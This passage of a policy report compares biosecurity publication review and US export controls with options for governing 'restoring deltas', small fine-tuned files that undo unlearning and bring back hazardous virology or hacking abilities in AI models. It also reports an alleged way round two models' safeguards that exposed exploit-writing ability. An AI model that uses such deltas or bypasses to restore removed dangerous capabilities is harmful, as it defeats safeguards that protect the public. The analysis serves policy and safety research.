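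The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board grew out of a 2004 report on seven kinds of research that could make biological weapons easier to develop, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). In December 2011, the board recommended leaving key details out of both papers. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its manuscript, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, and the editor of *Nature* called the recommendation unprecedented. The recommendation had no legal force. But NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

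Some virologists thought redaction would do more harm than good. Zimmer (2011), in *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, reported Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. Restricting the details would shut them out.

The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012. At the end of March, the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. Besides reading the clearer manuscripts, the board had heard from influenza specialists and seen unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's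 *NIH Statement* (2012). It concluded that the papers did not seem to contain anything that would "immediately enable misuse", as quoted by KFF. The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, and both papers came out that year.

In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka says the board reversed itself because his group had managed to explain how few changes the viruses then circulating would need to spread between ferrets. The small number of changes was a good reason to tell the people who monitor bird flu, but it was also why the papers had worried the board. A short list of changes is also hard to keep secret. Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta, so redaction could have protected the details but not the news that such a virus was possible.

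### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. The Netherlands had no law for reviewing scientific papers, and officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. They told Fouchier he needed a licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*. European export controls covered applied research in the life sciences but exempted fundamental research (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015), and Fouchier thought his work should have been exempt. He refused at first, then applied under protest. Publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence in April 2012.

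Erasmus took the government to court over the principle. On 20 September 2013, judges in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that publication without a permit would have breached European rules against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar studies in the Netherlands would also have needed permits. But in mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus had asked for a licence and received it.

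After the annulment, no Dutch court judgment settles whether a manuscript like Fouchier's is fundamental research. A restoring delta would probably have a weaker claim to the exemption for such research than his paper did, because it is a working tool as well as a finding. The case also shows that officials who have no rule that fits may use the nearest one, even if it was written with shipments of equipment in mind.

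### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The United States issued its first policy on dual-use life sciences research on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. It applied to particular kinds of federally funded experiments on particular agents. Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017. The 2017 policy set up a panel to review work that could produce pandemic pathogens. Critics cited by Reason (2025) say the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

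In May 2024, the government merged these policies into one with two categories. Category 1 was research likely to yield "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misuse with little or no modification, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. Category 2 covered work likely to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. According to Duke University's *DURC-PEPP Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers assessed their own projects. Those with a project in either category sent the funding agency a risk-mitigation plan before starting that part of the work, then reported on progress once a year for Category 1 and twice a year for Category 2.

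The National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025) notes that the 2024 policy called only for voluntary guidance on computational models. NSABB had a working group on these models by January 2025. That April, the National Academies held a workshop on publishing computational modeling studies because existing policies focused on laboratory work and gave little help in judging computational results.

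The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere. The term refers to experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. The order did not mention computational models.

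The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, uses seven outcomes instead of a list of agents. They include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund work that aims at one of these outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of it, if the consequences for society could be serious.

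Work that only might lead to one of the outcomes goes through several reviews before an agency may fund it. The lead researcher declares the risk in writing and, with a committee of at least five people at the institution, weighs it against the benefits. If the agency is interested, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan for a new national review panel. The panel should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then decides whether to fund the work. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work posed no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

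A mitigation plan now has to explain how the researchers will change their experiments to avoid dangerous gain of function altogether, since better safeguards alone aren't enough. The plan may include cybersecurity measures, limits on transferring technology, and a warning to journals before submission.

These policies give the government little direct power over publication. The 2026 text suggests that journals "consider" closer review of risky manuscripts, so the government's leverage is mainly over authors, through the conditions on their grants. Some journals already do such reviews. The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee after the H5N1 dispute, and its members have asked authors for changes but have not rejected a paper over safety or security, according to the same National Academies proceedings.

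In late 2026, much of the new system does not yet seem to be operating. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the review panel exists and NIH has issued its own guidance. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place, which set a deadline of 17 November, and 180 days in another, which runs until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and listed no NIH guidance.

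### Applying the policy to a restoring delta

Suppose a university team fine-tunes Evo 2 on the virus genomes its developers left out, then wants to post the resulting delta.

The delta is a research result, and the 2024 phrase about knowledge, products and technologies describes it well. The training also counts as life sciences research under the 2026 policy, because the definition includes bioinformatics. But the rules on dangerous gain-of-function apply only to research "with a biological agent", which means an organism, infectious material or a harmful component of one. A genome sequence on a hard drive doesn't seem to fit that definition. The policy also states that purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

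Work that is "not prohibited" could still be reviewed. Researchers have to consider informational risks, and the policy counts an information hazard among the serious consequences. A cautious university committee could reasonably decide to look at the delta, but the policy doesn't seem to require anyone to send it to the national panel. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, reads the computational provision similarly. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an actual organism resulting from the computer work.

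| Who trains the delta | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| University team with a federal grant, computing only | A written declaration by the lead researcher that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function |
| The same team, if it also plans to build a risky virus the model designed | Review by the university committee, the agency and the national panel; no funding if the work meets the full definition |
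| University team with private money, computing only | The university's own check against the same definitions |
| Company with no federal research funding | Nothing, though the government encourages equivalent checks |
| Team in a country of concern that wants a federal grant | Agencies may not fund it |

Even in the second row, the reviewers would mainly judge the planned virus. They could restrict the delta as part of the mitigation plan, but only if it was still private. If a team trained and posted its delta one year and applied to do the laboratory work the next, the file would already be public when reviewers first saw the proposal.

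Universities that receive federal life sciences funding must also report any gain-of-function work they do with private money. A delta trained purely on a computer would probably not need reporting, for the same reason it escapes review. The 2025 order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding and for draft legislation to fill any gaps. The 2026 policy still leaves this for a working group to explore, and states that stopping all such research would take a new law.

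The White House will convene a group to monitor the intersection of AI and biology, including computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as the administration's alternative to prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI. The group might eventually recommend rules for models, but the policy gives it no power to stop a release. The policy also doesn't cover deltas that restore knowledge of chemical weapons, nuclear matters or hacking.

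### Would the same kind of review work for deltas?

The main attraction of this system is that experts can examine a result before its release. A site like Hugging Face usually learns about a delta only after the upload. The H5N1 board also had virologists, unpublished data and security briefings, none of which a host is likely to have. The journals could end their delay, as they did after a few months, but they could not have undone publication.

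It is less certain that biosecurity experts could judge a delta. The new national panel must cover fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, including cybersecurity. Machine learning is not required, though the panel can add other fields. To judge a delta, the panel would need people who can run the modified model and tell whether a higher test score means the model is more dangerous. Even with the right people, the panel would probably disagree, since a third of the H5N1 board's votes were against publishing Fouchier's paper.

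Critics faulted the older policies for depending on lists, which can't anticipate new hazards. A list of restricted base models would have the same weakness and would go out of date within months. But MITRE (2023), a non-profit that advises the US government, pointed out that clear criteria for agents and experiments made the earlier policy easier to apply. Since the switch to outcomes, even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. For deltas, a list of sensitive training data might work better than either approach, because the data often determines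 what the delta can restore and changes more slowly than the models.

Dependence on federal funding is harder to fix. It works tolerably well in American biology because most large universities need government grants. Most people who modify open models have no such grant, and an agency has nothing to withdraw from an anonymous uploader or a company that pays for its own research. A review system for deltas would need legislation, or cooperation from the hosts, to cover either of them.

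Review can also hold back defensive work. 虎嗅网 reports that the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same publication that the new policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar worries about preparing for outbreaks. The government says that the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other countermeasures, and that the panel can complete urgent reviews within 30 days.

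With deltas, the burden would fall largely on people who test safeguards. Zhong and Raghunathan, Black and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all restored missing abilities in order to find out how well a safeguard had worked. A 90-day wait before each experiment would be far too long when the training takes a day.

Reviewers could avoid this problem by letting researchers train restoring deltas freely under decent security and stepping in only when researchers want to share one. This is reasonable because a delta is safer to make than a virus. A modified virus can infect someone in the laboratory and escape, so reviewers need to see the plan before the work begins. A delta on a secure computer harms nobody unless someone misuses or copies it. Review before sharing would also catch deltas that turn out more capable than their makers expected, which a review of the original proposal would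 miss.

### Redacting a delta

The December 2011 advice would have let the H5N1 authors publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. That is a hard compromise for a biology paper, because other scientists need the methods to check the result. The compromise is easier with a delta, because the most dangerous part is usually a separate file. Maiwald and colleagues could report that fine-tuning had undone their filter, and what that required, without releasing the restored model, which readers who make policy on open models have almost no need for.

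Withholding the file would hinder other researchers, so Racaniello's objection applies here too. The outsiders who learned most about Zephyr's unlearning could do so only because both versions of the model were public. Giving vetted researchers access to the file on a secure server would address part of the objection, but it would still exclude the unknown scientist he had in mind.

If the training data is public, the authors would need to withhold part of the recipe as well as the file, as Black and colleagues did. Publishing a deliberately incomplete delta is a worse option, because reviewers would have to test each version to learn how much of the hazardous capability it still restores.

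### A paper needs a laboratory

Someone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's paper would still have had to obtain the virus, equip a laboratory, keep animals and acquire skills that are hard to learn from reading. A restoring delta works as soon as someone adds it to its base model, and that person doesn't need the skill that went into training it. This makes the H5N1 board's test hard to apply to deltas. An alarming paper can still fail to "immediately enable misuse" because so much work remains. Reviewers of a delta would have to ask what the restored model lets its user do next.

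Someone using a biological model still needs a laboratory to turn the model's sequences into DNA and the DNA into a working virus. That gives the authorities another place to intervene, whatever happens to the delta. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy from 13 July 2027, and the same applies to benchtop DNA synthesis machines from 11 October. These rules, too, depend on federal funding. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online DNA orders, as Nextgov reported.

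Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. A model that regains the ability to break into computers can use it on any machine it can reach over the internet, so almost all the protection has to come before the delta is released or leaked.

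## United States export controls on model weights, 2025 to 2026

Dutch officials demanded an export licence for the H5N1 paper because they had no other tool. The United States also has a large system of export controls, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of the most advanced AI models to it. Four months later the department announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 it used a different power to restrict two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Neither measure mentions weight deltas, so whether American export law applies to them depends on general definitions, most of which were written for machines, chemicals and blueprints.

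### Items, lists and licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and know-how that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military or a weapons programme. The regulations apply to "items", which can be physical commodities, software or technology. With some exclusions, *Part 734* covers every item inside the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology.

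Whether an item within this scope needs a licence depends largely on the Commerce Control List, which has ten numbered categories, each divided into five lettered groups. In the code 4E091, for example, 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Items within the scope but not on the list are labelled EAR99. They usually need no export licence, unless another rule restricts the destination, the recipient or the intended use.

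Weights fit this scheme awkwardly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines software as a collection of programs, and a table of weights is hardly a program because it contains no instructions. Technology is "information necessary for" activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item. It can take almost any form, including blueprints, formulae, tables and "models". The word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so the drafters can't have had today's AI models in mind. The bureau put weights in group E, with technology, when it began to control them.

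### The part that makes the difference

Many entries on the list control only "required" technology, meaning the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Techniques A, B and C together can produce a version that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E allows a manufacturer to reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are required technology, even though the faster product also needs A, B and C.

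This test works somewhat like subtraction, and it would pick out a restoring delta. If the list controlled any model that could give real help with making a pathogen, an unlearned model would correspond to A, B and C, and the restoring delta to D and E, however small the file. The delta would meet the test even though it does nothing by itself, because D and E don't make a product by themselves either.

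The same phrase appears in the definition of "specially designed", where the bureau explains it as a "direct and proximate causal relationship". A garage door opener's signal could be used to set off an explosive, but the opener doesn't count as detonating equipment because its range and encoding suit it only to opening doors. By this reasoning, an adapter trained to restore virology would probably be controlled, while one that improves a model's general reasoning, and its virology slightly as a result, probably wouldn't be.

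The regulations define an "accessory" as something a product can work without but which makes it more useful, such as the grass-collecting bag on a riding lawnmower. An adapter fits this definition well. Some entries cover specially designed accessories for military aircraft as well as the aircraft. But the bureau used neither idea when it wrote its entry for weights. It chose a threshold of computing power, which doesn't identify which part of a model carries the hazard.

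### Exports that never leave the building

Sending an item out of the United States by any means is an export, and this includes emailing a file abroad. Technology can also be exported without crossing a border, through its "release" to a foreign person. A release occurs when the person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. The regulations call a release inside the United States a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled file in California, her employer has exported it to Brazil.

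Putting weights in group E, as technology, mattered because the deemed export rules cover technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If the bureau had classed weights as object code, a foreign engineer could have worked with them in an American office without a licence.

Sending technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption is not an export if no third party gets the means to decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, such as China. Passing on the decryption key requires the same authorisation as passing on the file if the sender knows that an unauthorised release will follow. A software licence key has the same classification as the software it unlocks.

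The licence-key rule makes an exception for keys that unlock dormant functions, a description that reasonably fits the key to one of El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models. For such keys, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds only that new features may affect how an item is classified.

### Publication and fundamental research

Technology and software generally fall outside the regulations once someone has "made [them] available to the public without restrictions" on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript or dataset to a journal's editors in the hope of publishing it. Under these rules, Fouchier could probably have submitted his paper without an export licence.

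The same exclusion applies to a restoring delta. If an uploader posts one openly on Hugging Face, the regulations no longer cover it, so it needs no licence from the bureau. The exclusion is less certain to cover a delta in a gated repository, because users must request access and may have to accept conditions.

A second exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". It applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A team that decides to hold back part of its results loses the exclusion for that part.

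This penalises caution, at least on paper, which is strange for a system meant to keep dangerous items out of the wrong hands. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the protein models whose missing abilities they had restored. If an American laboratory did the same, its weights would be subject to the regulations until it posted them for anyone to download. The practical burden would probably be small, since such weights would most likely be EAR99.

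Publishing a file doesn't always release it from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security still controls some published encryption software, as well as certain firearm files posted online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool that can make the gun or its frame. The firearm rule is the closest precedent for controlling a posted weight delta, because in both cases a machine does most of the skilled work. Extending the rule to weights would raise free-speech objections.

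### What entry 4E091 covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with advanced chips. It also created entry 4E091, which covers the parameters of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are any values learned during training, such as weights. The operation count includes the arithmetic steps in pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not data collection.

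The rule includes a worked method for counting operations in a simple network:

operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Each parameter takes part in two operations when the network processes an example and four more in calculating how to adjust that parameter. Researchers use the same formula as an approximation for language models. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

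The bureau treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected models above the threshold to make weapons development and cyberattacks significantly easier. A single stolen copy could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of the model's capabilities, and it would be very hard to stop that copy from spreading.

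Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The main exception was for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, where companies that met security standards could often receive weights without a licence. Employees of companies based in the United States or those allies were also exempt from the deemed-export requirement. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API.

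Weights made abroad could also fall under the entry if their developer trained them on controlled chips. A note extends this to weights later modified by fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits) or other techniques. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a developer therefore couldn't avoid the rule by doing the later training on uncontrolled chips.

The bureau exempted open weights. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because it thought nobody would find them worth stealing.

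Models derived from published weights also stayed exempt if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The first figure is 2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's introduction.) Separately, approved data-centre companies based in the allied countries could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside those countries.

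The drafters wrote the security standards with whole models in mind. Approved data centres had to take extra precautions with any connection fast enough to leak a model's weights within six months. An adapter is often about 1% of the size of its base model, so a connection just slow enough to avoid those precautions could leak one in under two days. Other standards, such as a cap on each connection's normal output, might still have caught the leak.

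### A rescission that left the text in place

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown calls the resulting position a policy of non-enforcement.

The government disowned the rule in its announcement but did not delete it. The official text of 17 August 2026 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights, including its references to 4E091 and fine-tuning. Exporters are unlikely to face penalties under 4E091 at present, but officials could revive it, and its wording is the best available guide to how an American control on weights would treat deltas.

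### Three invented files

Suppose an American company owns the 500-billion-weight model described above and has never published it. The first file is an adapter the company trained on 100 million tokens of its customers' documents. The second is the unlearning delta that removed the model's knowledge of pathogens. The third is an adapter that an outside researcher trained to restore pathogen knowledge to an open-weight model, using the same model size and amount of data as O'Brien and colleagues.

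| File | Operations used in its training | Does 4E091 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for the closed model | At most about 3 × 10²⁰ | Probably |
| Unlearning delta for the closed model | Depends on the method | Arguable |
| Restoring adapter for the open-weight model | At most about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | Almost certainly not |

The argument for covering the first adapter is that its numbers are values learned during training, for a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training the adapter took only about 1/400,000 as much computing as training the model, but the threshold applies to the model's total, which includes fine-tuning.

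The exporter's lawyers could reply that the parameters "for" a model are the full set needed to run it. The bureau's reasoning gives this reading some support. It feared that a thief would gain all of a model's abilities, and an adapter without its base model provides none of them. The lawyers could not argue this if the company merged the adapter into the model before sending it, since the merged weights are plainly parameters of a model above the threshold.

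The unlearning delta is harder to classify. If it came from subtracting one full set of weights from another, its numbers are not the weights of any model. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.20, the delta contains −0.30. One lawyer could argue that training produced the 0.50 and the 0.20, and that the −0.30 was only calculated from them. Another could argue that −0.30 is exactly what the model learned during unlearning. If the company had used a low-rank adapter to remove the knowledge, training would have set the file's numbers directly, and the delta would be in the same position as the first file. The classification could therefore depend on how the company removed the knowledge, which has little to do with what the delta can restore.

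Government lawyers could also cite the note on fine-tuning and quantization to argue that a transformed copy of controlled weights remains controlled. But that note concerns foreign-made weights, and unlike a delta, a quantized model still runs. A stronger argument might be that the delta is technology "required" to produce the original model, but 4E091 covers only parameters, not the technology for producing them. If all these arguments failed, the delta would probably be EAR99, like most ordinary goods.

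The gap matters most if the company publishes the unlearned model, because the exemptions could then work against the rule's purpose. A closed model can be exempt from the entry if it took less computing to train than someone would need to match the best published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Removing pathogen knowledge would barely lower such an average, just as unlearning hardly changed Zephyr's general-knowledge score. Publishing the unlearned model might therefore exempt the original, which retains that knowledge, as well.

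Someone who rebuilt the original from the published model and the delta could also argue that they derived it from published weights with no additional training, which is well within the allowance. On that view, a file on their computer would be exempt while an identical file on the company's server might need a licence. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might well reject the argument, but the notes do not cover models restored by arithmetic.

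The restoring adapter for the open-weight model is the clearest case, because training it used about one two-millionth of the computing the allowance permits. The researcher could train the same model on more than 600 trillion tokens, over a thousand times the data O'Brien and colleagues used for pre-training, and stay within the limit. The allowance makes sense for the large general-purpose models the bureau had in mind, but it is ineffective as a check on restored capabilities because restoring one takes so little computing.

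A rule about machine-written training data complicates even this case. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations use unpublished text from a single other model, the exporter must add the operations used to generate that text. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the exporter must add the operations used to train it too. If the researcher's data came entirely from the company's closed model, it would account for a minute share of the open-weight model's whole training but all of the *additional* training. Measured against the additional training alone, the data would exceed the one-tenth threshold, and the closed model's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would push the adapter far over the allowance. Measuring against the whole training fits the definition of operations better, since the definition includes pre-training, but the notes don't make clear which measure applies.

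Other parts of the list might also apply, such as Category 1, which includes microorganisms and toxins and has its own technology group. If a laboratory trained an adapter on unpublished methods for producing a controlled agent, officials could argue that the adapter contains controlled technology in another form. The laboratory could answer that nobody can read a method out of the adapter's weights, which only make the base model more likely to describe it. The outcome might depend on testing whether the modified model gives the method, and on whether any published source does too.

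If the researcher posts the adapter openly, all these questions fall away, because published technology is outside the regulations.

### The Mythos and Fable directive

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement did not rely on 4E091 and covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says that an American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards. The method reportedly exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Just Security, Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

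Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. The shutdown also cut off American customers, although the licence requirement was aimed at foreigners.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that particular exports need a licence, even when the published rules would not require one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security said that using a letter was not new but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

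The letter cited two authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence for any item its regulations cover if there is too great a risk that the item will reach a foreign military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for seeing that risk, but knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person in every country.

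On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order with a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

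### Whether a chat reply is an export

The weights of Mythos and Fable stayed on servers under Anthropic's control throughout, while foreign customers sent requests and received text. The letter nevertheless treated this access as a release of the models, which conflicts with the bureau's earlier position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the directive at the end of June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access and would hardly be needed if the bureau already had that power.

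The letter was also weak because it didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Information has to be necessary for one of those purposes to count as technology.

The government could more easily have defended a narrower argument, that some of the models' replies were themselves sensitive technology, because working attack code is dangerous whoever writes it. Mayer Brown suggests that such output may have been the bureau's real concern. But that concern would justify controls only on requests for attack code, and the letter stopped foreign customers from using the models for any purpose.

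Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. The directive is no longer in force, so the court may never decide that question.

Sending someone a delta involves much less doubt, because the recipient gets the numbers themselves and can copy, keep and apply them at any time. If the sender is in California and the recipient is in Toronto, the file has left the United States, which is plainly an export. If both are in California and the recipient is a foreign national, the transfer is a release as long as the numbers count as technology. A restoring delta is also easier to describe as "necessary" for something than Anthropic's models were, because it is what turns one particular unlearned model back into the original.

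Under the older opinions, letting a foreign virologist use a virology module that stays on its developer's servers would not be an export. Under the reasoning in the June letter, the developer would need a licence to serve her even if she worked in Boston. If that reasoning became established, it would burden developers who keep modules on their own servers, which is the best way to prevent copying.

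### Using a letter to control a delta

The June directive shows that the government can restrict an item that no list covers. Officials could send a similar letter to a company that holds an unlearning delta, a withheld module or a key. They could identify the exact file in the letter, so nobody would have to decide whether a difference between weights is a parameter. Compliance would also be simpler than it was for Anthropic, because a company can obey an order about a file by not sending it, whereas it has to shut down a service if it can't tell its foreign users from its American ones. Foreign employees who work with the file would still be a problem, as they were for Anthropic until the second letter.

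The legal basis would need to suit the hazard. The rule on military intelligence services makes sense for hacking. Just Security describes a power to require licences for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which might better suit a delta that restores knowledge of pathogens.

Private letters are a poor way to set general policy, however, because other developers with similar deltas would learn nothing from them. Commerce didn't publish its directive or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Some observers wondered whether the reason was the company's earlier dispute with the Department of War, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

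Commerce has a public alternative, the temporary 0Y521 series, which holds new items while officials decide how to classify them. Mayer Brown proposes using it for AI models once the government can say which technical features concern it. An entry for deltas could borrow the "peculiarly responsible" test and cover files that restore a specified hazardous capability, whatever their size or training cost. Exporters would then have to test what a delta does, which is expensive, but training compute could not replace testing as the criterion because a delta that restores a capability can take very little compute to train.

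Either approach works only while a known person or company holds the file privately. Officials can't send a letter to an anonymous uploader, and a delta is no longer subject to the regulations once someone has posted it openly.

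## Export controls on encryption activation tokens and intrusion software

Officials have already written export controls for licence keys that switch on encryption in a larger product. They have also tried to control hacking tools without obstructing the people who find and fix security flaws, an effort that took the United States eight years. Both sets of controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries established in 1996 to agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. Members approve changes by consensus and then put them into their own laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the main American encryption entries come from these lists.

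### Locked encryption and the key that opens it

The lists generally cover products that keep data secret with a conventional encryption key longer than 56 bits, which includes practically all modern encryption. They exempt encryption that the manufacturer has locked. The exemption depends on the term "cryptographic activation", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as any technique that specifically enables an item's encryption through a mechanism the manufacturer built. The mechanism must be tied to a single copy of the item or to one customer, who may have several copies. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on a serial number would qualify.

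If a network switch's encryption is unusable until the buyer enters a licence key, the controls don't cover the switch under entry 5A002.a until then. The key itself falls under 5A002.b, which controls "cryptographic activation tokens". The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, a statutory list that uses the Wassenaar entry numbers, describes two kinds of token. One turns an unlisted item into a listed encryption product, and the other adds listed functions to a product the controls already cover. Entries 5D002.b and 5E002.b extend the control to software and technology that do the same job, so the controls cover a key sent by email as well as one stored on a device.

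The controls don't cover a token that unlocks an ordinary retail product if users can install the product without much help and can't easily change its encryption. They also don't cover keys that unlock only digital signatures or banking transactions, because those functions don't count as encryption for keeping data secret under the control list. Locked products are exempt only if the lock is secure. Otherwise, the controls apply even before activation, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* explains.

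### How far the comparison with a restoring delta goes

A rule on unlearning deltas could work the same way. The unlearned model would circulate freely, like the locked switch, but the file that restores the capability would need an export licence. The file's size wouldn't matter, since the existing controls can cover a licence key only a few dozen characters long.

The definition of a token works only because the list already describes the product that the token creates. No entry describes a model that can help someone make a pathogen. The dormant entry for model weights, 4E091, is based on the number of training operations. An unlearned model and its original would normally fall on the same side of that threshold, so applying the delta would not change whether the model is controlled. To control deltas the way tokens are controlled, officials would first have to define the hazardous capability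 and choose a test for it.

The requirement for a secure lock would cause more trouble. An unlearned open-weight model would almost certainly fail it, because the capability is so easy to restore. If officials applied the requirement to the model, the model itself would need a licence, and controlling only the delta would achieve little. The developer could reply that the capability has been removed rather than locked. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the encryption rules don't apply where an item's encryption is "absent, removed or otherwise non-existent". But most unlearning probably doesn't meet that description, given Deeb and Roger's evidence that it mainly suppresses knowledge. Data filtering comes much closer to meeting it.

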